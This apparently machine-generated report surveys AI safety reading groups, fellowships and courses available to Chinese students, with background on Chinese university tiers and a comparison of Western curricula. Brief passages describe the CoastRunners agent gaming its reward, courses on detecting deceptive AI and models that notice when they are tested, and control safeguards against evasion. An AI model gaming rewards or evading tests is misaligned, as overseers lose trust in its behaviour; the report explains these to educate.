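# AI safety reading groups and nonprofit-run alignment courses for Chinese students

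## What these courses are and who they are for

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and loss of human control. Some students in China first study it outside their degrees, in student-run reading groups, short courses run by nonprofits or research institutes, or online courses from abroad. Many of these programmes start from an English-language syllabus written in Britain or the United States. No public register lists them, and some organisers may announce them only on WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese students use, so the total number is unknown.

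### AI safety and alignment

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as planning a terrorist attack. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Chinese public figures have raised both risks. In May 2023, Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, warned of losing control of advanced AI. Later that year, at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun raised the danger of terrorists misusing AI and called for people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of the Beijing organisation's newsletter.

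Alignment, in Chinese 对齐 (duiqi), is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The standard example of a system that fails at this comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. They wanted the agent to win races, but the reward they used in training was the points the game gives for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and learned to circle there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

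The fault came from a mismatch between the researchers' goal and the score they used to represent it, not from an attack or a malfunction. The mismatch is harmless in a game, but alignment researchers worry about the same problem in systems that write software, give advice or act on a person's behalf.

Much Chinese alignment research deals with chatbots. The PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab at Peking University works on, among other things, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. In 2023 the lab released a variant that puts explicit safety constraints on this training. A group from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University built CValues, a test of how well Chinese-language models match human values. It scores models on "safety" (how much harmful content their answers contain)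 and "responsibility" (whether the answers offer positive guidance and care). A course with duiqi ("alignment") in its title can therefore be about making chatbots give acceptable answers or about keeping control of systems more capable than people, so organisers need to tell applicants which to expect.

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese universities already use it in the names of degree subjects such as 网络空间安全 (cyberspace security). A student who sees "AI安全" (AI safety) on a poster may therefore expect a course on hacking and data protection. A fuller title such as AI安全与对齐 ("AI Safety and Alignment"), which Concordia AI used for a forum in 2023, makes this misunderstanding less likely.

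### What each format involves

The hours given below are typical in English-speaking countries. Chinese organisers often borrow the formats but are free to set different hours.

In a reading group, participants meet to discuss set texts, without grades or credit. Groups typically meet weekly or fortnightly for one to two hours, and participants read for another hour or two beforehand, unless the group reads together at the start. Most groups take anyone who turns up. Participants produce nothing at the end and can miss a meeting without consequence, which makes a group easy to start but makes it hard to tell afterwards who learned what.

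In AI safety, a "fellowship" is usually a selective introductory course, unpaid and without credit, whereas in most of academia the word means a paid research post. Applicants fill in a form with a few short answers, and some organisers interview them. The organiser then sorts successful applicants into cohorts, typically of five to ten people, who take the whole course together. Each cohort has a facilitator, who leads the discussion without lecturing. Courses commonly run for six to ten weeks and take two to five hours a week, including reading, for a total of 12 to 50 hours. Some organisers ask for a short essay or presentation in the last week, while others ask only for regular attendance.

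A nonprofit-run course may have the same weekly routine as a fellowship, but an organisation is responsible for it. Staff set a calendar, recruit and train facilitators, run several cohorts at once and can repeat the course the following term. They are also more likely to issue a certificate and to require written exercises or a final project, which can add some weeks of work. A team that wants to offer a broad public introduction has reason to accept nearly every applicant, while a team looking for future researchers may ask for programming experience or a grounding in machine learning.

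These labels overlap. A student club can run a fellowship from a nonprofit's syllabus and call it a reading group. Someone comparing two programmes will learn more from their weekly hours, acceptance rates and the work participants hand in than from their names.

### What changes outside the degree

Without course credit, students have less reason to keep up with AI safety reading when they also have examinations, internships and, for many Chinese undergraduates, preparation for the postgraduate entrance examination. Attendance will probably fall as the term goes on, so an enrolment figure alone is a poor measure of a programme's reach. A useful record covers who applies, takes part and finishes, broken down by type of university, region and field of study.

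Because there is no set syllabus, organisers can replace a reading within a week when the field changes, which a university committee cannot do, and can admit students of law, philosophy and computer science to the same course. But no outside body checks the choice of texts, and two courses with the same title may share hardly any readings. The value of a certificate therefore depends on what its reader knows about the organiser.

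Students cannot count on having a teacher. Facilitators are often students who took a similar course a term or a year earlier, and they may be no better than the cohort at spotting errors in a technical paper. How easily they can find an expert depends partly on where they live. Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, said in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his organisation had documented around 31 groups in China that have published a few papers on AI safety. The five cities with the most groups were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. A club in one of those cities has some chance of finding a researcher to visit. Elsewhere, organisers probably depend on video calls and well-chosen texts, though nobody appears to have published evidence on how Chinese groups handle this.

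### Who runs them

Student groups cost the least to run and are the shortest-lived, because their leaders graduate within a few years. Unless someone younger takes over, the group loses its reading list and contacts. A group may be a registered university society or a few friends with a shared folder, which is one reason outsiders struggle to count them.

Social enterprises and nonprofits can outlast a graduating class because they employ people. "Nonprofit" is a loose label here. Concordia AI (安远AI), for example, calls itself a "Beijing-based social enterprise" in its newsletter and says it has no affiliation to, or funding from, any government or political group. Tse called it an "independent social enterprise" in his interview, and the same label appears in his biographies on the sites of the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, and of a Singapore government event (SCAI's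 *Brian Tse*, 2025). In the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, the term is "Beijing-based startup". Speakers often supply their own biographies, so the agreement between these pages is weak evidence about the organisation's status.

A social enterprise exists for a social purpose and may also earn money by selling services. It may be registered as a company or as a nonprofit, so a university or donor who needs to know which should ask for the registration papers. Tse described three lines of work at Concordia AI: standards and policy, collaboration with AI companies on safety frameworks, and international dialogue. Courses for students were not among them, although the organisation's 2023 newsletter lists support for AI safety communities in China.

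Research institutes contribute expertise and buildings, and some have close ties to the state. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper on possible Chinese partners for other governments' AI safety institutes, describes both the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as "government-backed". The paper covers research, standards and international cooperation, and doesn't show whether these institutes teach beginners. They do host events, such as the 2023 forum on safety and alignment, a full day of talks at the Beijing Academy's annual conference by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and elsewhere. A student can learn a good deal from such a day, but it lacks the weeks of reading and discussion that make up a course. University laboratories can also help people who never join a course. The Peking University lab, for example, published OmniSafe, a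 free software framework for safe reinforcement learning, with guides that newcomers can follow.

Online science communities host talks and reading series, usually on several subjects including AI safety. Participants may include working engineers as well as students, and some communities charge a fee. Overseas providers, such as the British nonprofit BlueDot Impact, enrol individuals online. A student can take such a course without a local group if they can discuss the readings in English and access the provider's website.

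### University tiers and student numbers

Whether a programme serves "Chinese students" depends heavily on which universities its participants attend. Chinese universities form a steep hierarchy, and the upper tiers are known by the names of three state funding schemes.

The government began Project 211 in 1995 to strengthen about a hundred universities, and eventually chose 115. In 1998 it began Project 985, which concentrated money on 39 of them in the hope of making them world-class. It has since replaced both projects with the Double First-Class scheme (双一流), which supports universities and individual disciplines and now includes 147 universities. Students and employers still use "985" and "211" as shorthand for a university's rank. In this report, "elite campus" means one of the 39 Project 985 universities unless stated otherwise.

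The other undergraduate universities rank below those on these lists, and there is also a large vocational sector. Vocational colleges (高职, 专科) award diplomas, usually after three years, while newer and far fewer vocational universities award bachelor's degrees. The latest official counts come from the national statistical bulletin on education, *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), which covers only the mainland and omits military academies.

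| Type of institution | Institutions in 2025 | Average students per institution | Students on programmes at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary undergraduate universities | 1,278 | 17,518 | 21.36 million |
| Vocational undergraduate universities | 87 | 16,882 | 0.52 million |
| Vocational colleges | 1,554 | 10,075 | 17.66 million |

A further 248 institutions teach adults, bringing the total to 3,167. Another 4.30 million people were studying for master's degrees and doctorates. The last column of the table is based on the level of the programme, regardless of the institution. The 87 vocational universities have about 1.5 million students in total, based on their average size, so most of their students must still be taking diplomas.

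Vocational diploma students make up about 45 per cent of the 39.5 million people on ordinary and vocational programmes below postgraduate level. In 2025, vocational colleges admitted more new students (5.52 million) than ordinary undergraduate programmes did (5.04 million). An organiser who advertises only at undergraduate universities misses nearly half of this population.

The elite campuses amount to about 3 per cent of ordinary undergraduate universities, and the Double First-Class universities to 11 to 12 per cent. Both shares are approximate because the lists include military universities, which the official total excludes. The bulletin has no student numbers for the lists. A newspaper article in 时代周报, *超30个“双一流”高校建新校区，约半数在中西部和东北* (2026), puts the Double First-Class share at about 10 per cent of all enrolled students, without stating a method. If "all" means the 39.5 million, that is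 roughly four million people.

The division is also geographic. 时代周报 places 87 of the 147 universities in the east of the country and 60 in the centre and west. 刘 (2026) reports in *“双一流”列入31省份规划，谁先迎来破局？* that Beijing alone has 34, although Henan has the most higher-education institutions of all ranks, with 178. A course that recruits through friends at Beijing universities can therefore fill its places several times over without reaching the provinces where many students live.

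The categories are also changing. The 2026 list has 1,412 institutions at undergraduate level, 47 more than the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026年全国高校名单公布，本科高校新增47所达1412所* (2026). That number includes vocational universities, since the previous year's 1,278 and 87 add up to 1,365. In January 2026 officials announced that a third round of the Double First-Class scheme would follow, according to Zou's *Education bolstered to meet strategic needs* (2026). In June the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a moderate widening of the scheme, according to 第一财经's *国务院：聚焦优势学科和战略急需适度扩大“双一流”建设范围* (2026). Newspapers still gave the membership as 147 in October. A university outside the scheme today may join it next year, so organisers should ask for the name of each applicant's institution on the application form and sort the institutions into tiers later. They can then use the same list to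 compare intakes from different years.

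## Which programmes are on record

As of late October 2026, public sources document three programmes in mainland China that taught AI safety over more than a single event. Concordia AI ran a lecture series and later a fellowship, and a mathematics institute in Beijing ran a short technical course in 2025. The sources contain no participant numbers for any of the three and no sign of a second round. Other programmes may exist that recruited only through WeChat.

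### Concordia's lecture series

The earliest of these programmes appears in a 2022 thread on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, the user jskatt wrote that most alignment projects seemed to serve English speakers, and admitted having looked into China very little. A research analyst at Concordia, then called Concordia Consulting (安远咨询), replied that the consultancy had recently finished "the first ever lecture series on AI alignment in China". The series therefore ended in 2022 or shortly before.

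The analyst named six speakers. Rohin Shah was a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jacob Steinhardt taught at the University of California, Berkeley, David Krueger at the University of Cambridge and the physicist Max Tegmark at MIT. Brian Christian had written *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on the subject. A student club would struggle to book these speakers, so Concordia's contacts abroad probably mattered a good deal. None of the six was a Chinese researcher, which is relevant to the later criticism that Chinese groups repeat Western ideas.

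To publicise the lectures, Concordia translated several alignment texts from English into Chinese. The analyst did not give their titles, so an organiser who wants to reuse them will have to ask Concordia. (Another commenter in the thread wanted translators to translate a whole introductory course.) The analyst also did not say how many lectures there were, how many people attended or whether many of them were students. The speakers presumably lectured in English, but Concordia may have provided interpretation or subtitles.

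Concordia itself makes the claim to be first, and whether it is true depends on what counts as alignment. In a February 2022 talk, the same analyst said many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model). Fewer worked on how to specify a system's goals. A university could have run an earlier seminar on robustness that would not count as a lecture series on alignment.

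Single events came before Concordia's series. Zhang Hongjiang, the chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had already discussed the safety of highly capable AI with Stuart Russell at a large Chinese AI conference. Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on alignment whose Chinese translation Zhang had endorsed. Nobody who replied in the forum thread disputed that Concordia's was the first full series, but this is weak evidence because few people who run seminars in Chinese would have read an English-language forum.

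### Concordia's fellowship

In November 2023, Concordia AI advertised for a full-time technical community manager in issue #5 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It also wanted part-time affiliates for four working groups, which covered technical safety content, outreach and strategy, Chinese AI governance, and international AI governance. Every post required Mandarin. The advertisement did not mention a course, but it is good evidence that Concordia intended to build a technical community in China.

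The evidence for a course comes from Concordia's own survey of the field, published on 14 May 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) lists among Concordia's achievements that it "organized the first AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship program in China", and names "technical AI safety field-building in China" as one of Concordia's three main areas of work. The list also includes the June 2023 forum at the Beijing Academy and the British AI safety summit of November 2023, and refers readers to Concordia's annual review for 2023. The fellowship therefore probably took place in 2023, but the survey establishes only that it had been organised by May 2024.

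The programme's name suggests an introductory course, but it could also have been a programme of supervised research. Public sources don't establish which it was, and they don't include the syllabus or the number of people who applied or finished. Anyone planning a similar course would do well to ask Concordia for these details first, because even a rough account of which weeks went badly would be more useful than another English syllabus.

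A university considering Concordia as a partner may also want to know that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclosed these fees and said that none of the work related to their report.

Concordia AI itself remains active, and the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists regular issues up to 29 October 2026. Between May and October the newsletter announced a new edition of the survey, a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models, and a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. No headline from those months mentions a course or reading group.

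That is weak evidence that the fellowship has stopped, because the newsletter is in English and Concordia described its subscribers in 2024 as people in AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. Concordia also has a WeChat account, where it is much more likely to recruit Chinese students. A newer programme might also be listed in the 2026 edition of the survey, which was published on 14 July with a companion website.

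### Tianxia

Another commenter in the 2022 thread named Tianxia (天下) and Concordia as the main organisations in the field, and offered to introduce people who wanted to join their communities. The offer suggests that Tianxia had members or regular contacts at the time, but the commenter did not say whether it ran reading groups, gave career advice or only kept a mailing list.

No later trace of a Tianxia programme for students has turned up. The name is hard to search for because *tianxia* is a common literary word meaning "all under heaven" and appears in the names of many companies, books and games. An organiser will get further by asking people who worked on AI safety in China in 2022 than by searching.

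### Courses and events at Chinese institutes

The best-documented course on the mainland is a technical one, "Safety of Large Language Models", which the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA), a research institute, offered in April 2025. The course had an English description and may have been taught in English. Tsinghua University's listing for *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) shows five classes, about 12 hours of teaching in total, in a classroom and on Zoom. They were scheduled for Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 09:50 to 12:15, between 16 and 25 April. A student fellowship would usually spread those hours over several weeks, leaving time to read between meetings.

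BIMSA designed *Safety of Large Language Models* for graduate students and technical professionals with experience in machine learning and natural language processing, but the first two lectures still cover how language models work and how developers train them. Later lectures cover detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model misbehave. According to the course description, students also learn about recent work on aligning models with human intent and values.

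Tsinghua's listing included the Zoom meeting number and password, so anyone who saw it could probably have joined, but the prerequisites and weekday morning sessions would have kept out most undergraduates. Because the listing is a plan, it is strong evidence of what the institute offered and when, but it doesn't show how many people came.

Web searches turned up no AI safety course or reading group for students at three larger institutions: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They do have people who could teach one. The newsletter reported in November 2023, for example, that the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had released two papers on alignment that month. In one, the researchers found that language models did far better on open-ended safety questions than on multiple-choice ones, and argued that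 the models had memorised safe answers without understanding safety. Institutes like these may teach students through internships or internal seminars that outsiders never see.

The public events that they and others hold are one-offs. On 19 November 2023, the Shanghai AI Industry Association and the city's Xuhui District government held a forum on the safety and alignment of large models. About 30 companies, laboratories and universities attended, and the talks covered value alignment, technical standards and ways to test models. Concordia AI thought it was probably the association's first public event on the subject. The forum was for professionals, but its list of speakers would help a student group looking for guests.

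Safety talks at the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety helped to arrange, reached far more people by the organisers' count. The Center's newsletter *AISN #28* (2023) reports more than 30,000 viewers, compared with roughly 300 researchers at each of the Center's social events at two leading machine-learning conferences. The viewer figure does not show how long people watched or how many were students. The Center also ran two online cohorts of its course, Introduction to ML Safety, in 2023, but whether anyone in China took part is unknown.

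The United Nations University's summer school in Shanghai came closer to a course, though on the related subject of responsible and sustainable AI. The university reported 54 participants, including master's and doctoral students, early-career researchers and professionals. They came from many countries, with large groups from China and the United Arab Emirates. The programme covered both theory and practical uses of AI. An organiser can therefore gather a mixed group of this size in Shanghai for a programme on the responsible use of AI, but a student club lacks the standing that a UN body has with Chinese hosts.

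### How a Chinese online reading group works

No AI safety reading group run by students at a mainland university is on public record, but a well-documented group on another subject gives an idea of how one might operate. The online science community 集智俱乐部 (Swarma Club) runs reading groups (读书会) on complex systems, such as brains or ecosystems, whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. In June 2024 it launched "AI by Complexity", a reading group on whether studying such systems could help people understand and design AI models.

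Six people started the group. Three were academics, at the University of California San Diego, Beijing Normal University and the City University of Macau, and three were graduate students at Beijing Normal. Swarma handled the publicity, registration and broadcasting, so students could help to lead a large public programme without building an organisation to run it.

Regular sessions ran on Mondays from 20:00 to 22:00. A longer opening session on 17 June 2024, from 18:50 to 22:00, introduced the whole subject. After ten minutes of introductions, five of the founders and a professor from Fudan University each spoke for 25 or 30 minutes, on topics from the brain's energy use to the link between data compression and intelligence. A 20-minute discussion followed.

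This is very different from a discussion of set texts. For each talk, Swarma published a summary, a few key concepts and a list of references. The lists for the opening night had about 40 entries, all in English, which is far too many to read in a week, so they must have served as further reading. Later sessions had a shorter slot and may have left more room for discussion, but a student in China who signs up for a 读书会 could reasonably expect to listen to a speaker. An organiser who wants a discussion among eight people should say so in the advertisement.

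Members registered on Swarma's website and paid a fee, which let them join a group chat and watch recordings of every session. Any member could apply to give a talk, and Swarma refunded the fee of those who did and gave them a share in the materials that the group produced. The refund rewards preparation without paying wages, but it leaves the fee to those who feel least ready to speak in public, which is a drawback for a group that wants to reach beyond well-off students.

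More than 100 people had joined before the opening session. In a group that large, people can miss a week and catch up from the recording, and a few inactive members do no harm. But nobody is likely to notice that a particular student has stopped following. A safety course could broadcast a talk to everyone and then split the audience into cohorts, each with a facilitator. There is no public record of anyone testing this in China.

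### The mainland programmes compared

The table gives details of each mainland programme. "Silent" means no later announcement is known, which is weaker evidence that a programme has ended than a notice of closure.

| Organiser and programme | Years | Format | Language | Admission | Participants | Status in late 2026 | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia, lecture series on alignment | Ended in 2022 or shortly before | Guest lectures | Not published | Not published | Not published | Ended | Low to moderate: forum reply by a staff member |
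| Tianxia | Named in 2022 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Silent since 2022 | Very low: one forum comment |
| Concordia AI, AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship | By May 2024, probably 2023 | Fellowship, details not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Silent since May 2024 | Low: one line in the organiser's own report |
| BIMSA, Safety of Large Language Models | April 2025 | Five classes, in person and on Zoom | Not published; description in English | Intended for people with machine-learning experience | Not published | Ended; no repeat found | Good for the timetable, none for attendance |
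| Swarma Club, AI by Complexity (not a safety course) | From June 2024 | Weekly online talks | Chinese, with English references | Open registration, with a fee | Over 100 members at the start | Not established | Good for the format, none for completion |

The information for every entry comes from an organiser, a host or, for Tianxia, a single commenter. None of the programmes has an outside evaluation or a published account by a participant. The table therefore gives evidence of what people offered, but almost none of what students learned. It is also not reliable evidence of a trend, because a gap between 2022 and 2025 could mean that little happened or that organisers moved their announcements from the open web to WeChat.

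The same caution applies to claims of being first. Advertising a course launched in 2026 as the first in China would be false, because Concordia's fellowship came earlier. Even a claim to be the first at a particular university needs checking with its student societies and computer science department.

### Hong Kong and NYU Shanghai

A reading group in Hong Kong and an open course at NYU Shanghai belong in a separate list because their organisers work under different conditions. Hong Kong has its own legal system, English is an official language there, and residents can open many foreign websites that mainland networks block. NYU Shanghai is under mainland law, but it is a joint venture with New York University, teaches in English, and has wider internet access on campus than most Chinese universities.

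| Organiser and programme | Years | Format | Language | Admission | Participants | Status in late 2026 | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hong Kong, reading group | From May 2026 | Evening discussion of one text, then drinks | English announcements | All backgrounds; host approves registrations | Not published | Began in 2026; later meetings not confirmed | Good for the launch, none for attendance |
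| NYU Shanghai, AI for Society | Spring 2024 | Online mini-course | Chinese and English course page | Online enrolment | Not published | Later runs not confirmed | Moderate: organiser's course page |

AI Safety Hong Kong (2026) announced its first meeting for 14 May and chose to discuss "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields. This makes it an unusual first text for a safety group, but it requires no technical knowledge and gives sceptics and enthusiasts something to debate.

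The group picks one paper, blog post or chapter for each meeting, on alignment, governance or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Newcomers can join at any point because no meeting depends on the one before, but someone who attends for a year may still lack a systematic understanding of the field.

According to AI Safety HK Socials' registration page, *AI Safety Reading Group & Social Drinks*, the discussion runs from 18:30 to 20:30 and the drinks until 22:00, and people may come for the drinks alone. Total attendance would therefore overstate how many people read the text, so the group would need to record attendance at the discussion separately. The group is city-wide and open to people of any background, so it shouldn't count as a student programme without evidence about who attends.

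NYU Shanghai's *AI Series* was a broader course on AI and society, with safety as one theme. Its page starts with the question of how important AI safety is to humanity, then covers the values that matter in developing AI models, ways of bringing overlooked groups into debates on governance, and how people in finance, education, law and engineering could learn from one another. A student who wanted to understand alignment would have needed further study.

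The university's bilingual page is still a useful precedent. Each question appeared in Chinese and English, so readers could see how the university translated terms such as "AI safety" (AI安全) and "stakeholders" in context. The university used Open edX, a free platform for online courses, so an organiser with some technical help could copy the arrangement. The page doesn't show whether the lectures were also in both languages.

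### Looking for programmes that are not listed

An organiser on the mainland can find programmes that a search of the open web misses, and an afternoon's search could prevent a term of duplicated work. The obvious starting point is WeChat's search function, which covers public accounts that ordinary search engines index poorly. Useful subject terms are AI安全 (AI safety), AI对齐 (AI alignment), 价值对齐 (value alignment) and 大模型安全 (safety of large models). Each is worth combining with a word for the format, such as 读书会 (reading group), 工作坊 (workshop), 训练营 (training camp) or 暑期学校 (summer school).

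Many of the results will be about something else. Zhou, Ng and Tse found in 2024 that Chinese industry associations working on 安全 concentrated on content and data security, and courses under that name are likely to do the same. Searches for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) also bring up irrelevant results. In the 2022 forum thread, somebody suggested an annual conference on the subject, due to meet in Lanzhou. Another commenter machine-translated its website and concluded that the organisers wanted to advance AI and had little interest in its safety. The syllabus or list of talks is usually a quicker way than the title to tell whether a programme covers AI safety.

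The QR code for joining a WeChat group expires after a week, so the one on a poster from last term may not work even if the group still meets. Writing to the account that published the poster is more reliable.

University laboratories are worth contacting too. Zhou, Ng and Tse identified 11 research groups central to work on the safety of advanced AI, mostly in universities and mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher who had guided at least three relevant papers in about a year. Concordia put the full list in an online database. Laboratories commonly hold weekly meetings where students present papers, and some may admit visitors who ask. These meetings would not appear in a list of courses, but for a student with the right background they may be the closest thing to a reading group on campus.

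For each programme found, it helps to note the date of the latest announcement, who admits participants and how many people finished the last round. If any of these is unknown, the organiser should record that and ask again the following term.

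## Choosing a format and a base curriculum

An organiser who finds no programme to join can start from an existing syllabus. Groups in Europe and North America have published several for beginners, some with session plans and training materials for facilitators. Their hours and formats are well documented, but we can only infer how well they suit undergraduates in China, because the mainland programmes have published so little about themselves.

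### From application to final project

Fellowship organisers ask applicants why they want to join and when they are free, because eight people can only meet every week if their timetables overlap. Selection can be strict; the Harvard student group that runs the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* has received more than a hundred applications in a semester and accepted about half. It may also sort cohorts by experience, so that some students don't spend a meeting on basics they already know.

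BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has a weekly routine typical of online courses. Participants spend two to three hours on reading and short written exercises, then join a two-hour video call with about eight others. The written exercises give quieter people something prepared to say.

Facilitators normally work from a plan. *Template Session Plans* (2024), a document for BlueDot's facilitators, provides activities for every week, starting with an icebreaker. Facilitators copied the activities into their cohort's shared document just before each meeting because BlueDot kept revising them during the course. Some groups also set ground rules. One university course, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, asks people in its opening agenda to give their names before speaking and to keep laptops closed during discussion.

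Many courses end with a project. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024) gave participants four weeks for one, with a weekly check-in of one to two hours. They could, for example, write a short report or criticise a claim about AI safety they disagreed with. The center's list of the best projects from spring 2025 includes one on whether China will centralise its computing power by 2030, so a project can also cover local questions that the syllabus leaves out.

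### From AGI Safety Fundamentals to BlueDot

Most of these courses derive from AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, which began in Cambridge, England. A reading group there discussed technical papers, but beginners could not follow and stopped coming, while regular members had to keep explaining the same ideas. So the organisers wrote an introductory course, then opened it to applicants online. By late 2021 a cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), and organisers grouped people with similar backgrounds together.

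BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, took over the course and has rewritten it several times. Its *AI Alignment* (2023) kept much of Richard Ngo's original structure. Early weeks covered theoretical problems such as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave in unintended ways in other situations. A later version, with eight taught units and four project units, gave more room to current techniques, according to BlueDot Impact's unit list. The present course has six units and no project. Graduates with coding experience can apply for a separate 30-hour project course.

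A Chinese course that "follows BlueDot" could therefore follow any of these syllabuses, so its organisers should state the version and date. The Toronto student group TAISI (2025) handled this well. It reproduced the eight taught weeks of the alignment course almost unchanged, linked to the original and said that the fellowship was not a BlueDot initiative.

### Four base curricula compared

BlueDot's technical course is one of four well-documented starting points. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) publishes the syllabus of its eight-week reading group. The Center for AI Safety teaches from a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). AI Safety Collab, a programme that pools the work of many local groups, has used the Atlas for introductory courses.

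The table gives the order of topics. The first two weeks for the Center for AI Safety come from its course page, and the rest are based on the assumption that the course follows the book's chapters. The Atlas rows are chapters, which organisers combine to fit the weeks they have.

| Week or chapter | BlueDot | MAIA | Center for AI Safety | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technical challenge | Trends and timelines | AI fundamentals | Capabilities |
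| 2 | Training safer models | Outer alignment | Catastrophic risks | Risks |
| 3 | Detecting danger | Inner alignment | Safety of single systems | Strategies |
| 4 | Understanding AI | Threat models | Safety engineering | Governance |
| 5 | Minimising harm | Control and scalable oversight | Complex systems | Evaluations |
| 6 | Start contributing | Interpretability and evaluations | Machine ethics | Specification |
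| 7 | | Governance and liability | Collective action problems | Generalisation |
| 8 | | Research and careers | Governance | Scalable oversight |
| 9 | | | | Interpretability |

"Outer alignment" is about whether the goal developers specify matches what they want, and "inner alignment" is about whether the trained system pursues that goal. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. "Control" covers safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

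The courses also differ in their practical terms.

| | BlueDot | MAIA | Center for AI Safety | Atlas, with AI Safety Collab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 30, over six days or six weeks | Eight weekly meetings of unstated length; no work outside them | About 5 a week for nine weeks, then four project weeks | Weekly hours not published; eight weeks in 2025, four plus orientation in early 2026 |
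| Prerequisites | Basic grasp of how language models are trained | None stated; self-paced introduction to machine learning | None | None stated |
| Reuse | Sharing and adapting allowed, with credit and distinct branding | No licence stated | Non-commercial copying; no adapted versions | "Open source"; ask for the exact licence |
| Changes | Several new syllabuses since 2023 | Revised between terms | Fixed printed edition | Authors revise chapters individually |
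| Official Chinese version | None found | None found | None found | None found; proposed in 2025 |

BlueDot has the clearest terms for reuse. A group can share and adapt BlueDot's resource lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, provided it credits BlueDot and makes clear who runs the course (BlueDot Impact, 2026). This permission doesn't cover many of the linked readings, which other people own, so an organiser may need the owners' consent to copy or translate them.

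A local group can also ask to host an official BlueDot cohort, with a paid facilitator and BlueDot certificates. The facilitator must have worked for BlueDot or know the field well, and every participant must pass BlueDot's selection process. These requirements would be hard for a first group at a provincial university to meet.

MAIA's syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is good evidence of what a student group considers current. It covers methods for detecting deceptive AI and "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Neither appeared in the topic list for the same week in the spring version, which MAIA keeps online. An organiser without a licence should ask before copying the syllabus, but can use the order of topics as a guide when choosing other texts.

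The Center for AI Safety's book suits a mixed group best because it draws on engineering, economics and philosophy, and Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, says readers can follow the main points without the formulas. The book is long, though. The chapter on collective action problems alone runs to more than 80 pages, so a Chinese cohort reading in English would need extracts. The open-access edition also has a "no derivatives" licence, so nobody may share a translation without permission. An organiser who wants a course in Chinese should settle the question of permission before choosing the book. The Center's website also has slides, videos, quizzes and discussion questions. The Center was still recruiting for the course in autumn 2025, when Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, advertised a cohort running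 from November to February.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) goes deeper into technical safety. It has a chapter each on evaluations, scalable oversight and interpretability, which the Center's book covers briefly. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, according to the team's appeal for funds on Manifund, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*. Mandarin was the team's first choice for a professional translation, but only budgets of €134,000 or more included one. The translation may never have been funded, since the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), still listed English as the only language in July 2026.

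Organisers have used the Atlas on very different schedules. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists a ten-day bootcamp, a seven-week reading group in Vancouver, and a French master's course with seven two-hour sessions and a project. It also lists a Russian-speaking group that used the Atlas for eight weeks. A course can therefore use the Atlas even when English is not the participants' first language, though the list doesn't give the language of that group's texts or discussions.

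AI Safety Collab, run by the European network ENAIS, is no longer an obvious route for beginners. In 2025 it offered an eight-week course plus an optional four-week project, using the Atlas for the technical track and BlueDot's readings for the governance track (ENAIS, 2025). The next round had only four discussion weeks and could not pay facilitators (ENAIS, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, 2025). From August 2026 the programme ran a fellowship on how to make the long-term future go well, and ENAIS asked for applicants who already had a relevant background (*Applications Open*, 2026). A Chinese group can still use the Atlas, but shouldn't count on AI Safety Collab to handle its applications and scheduling.

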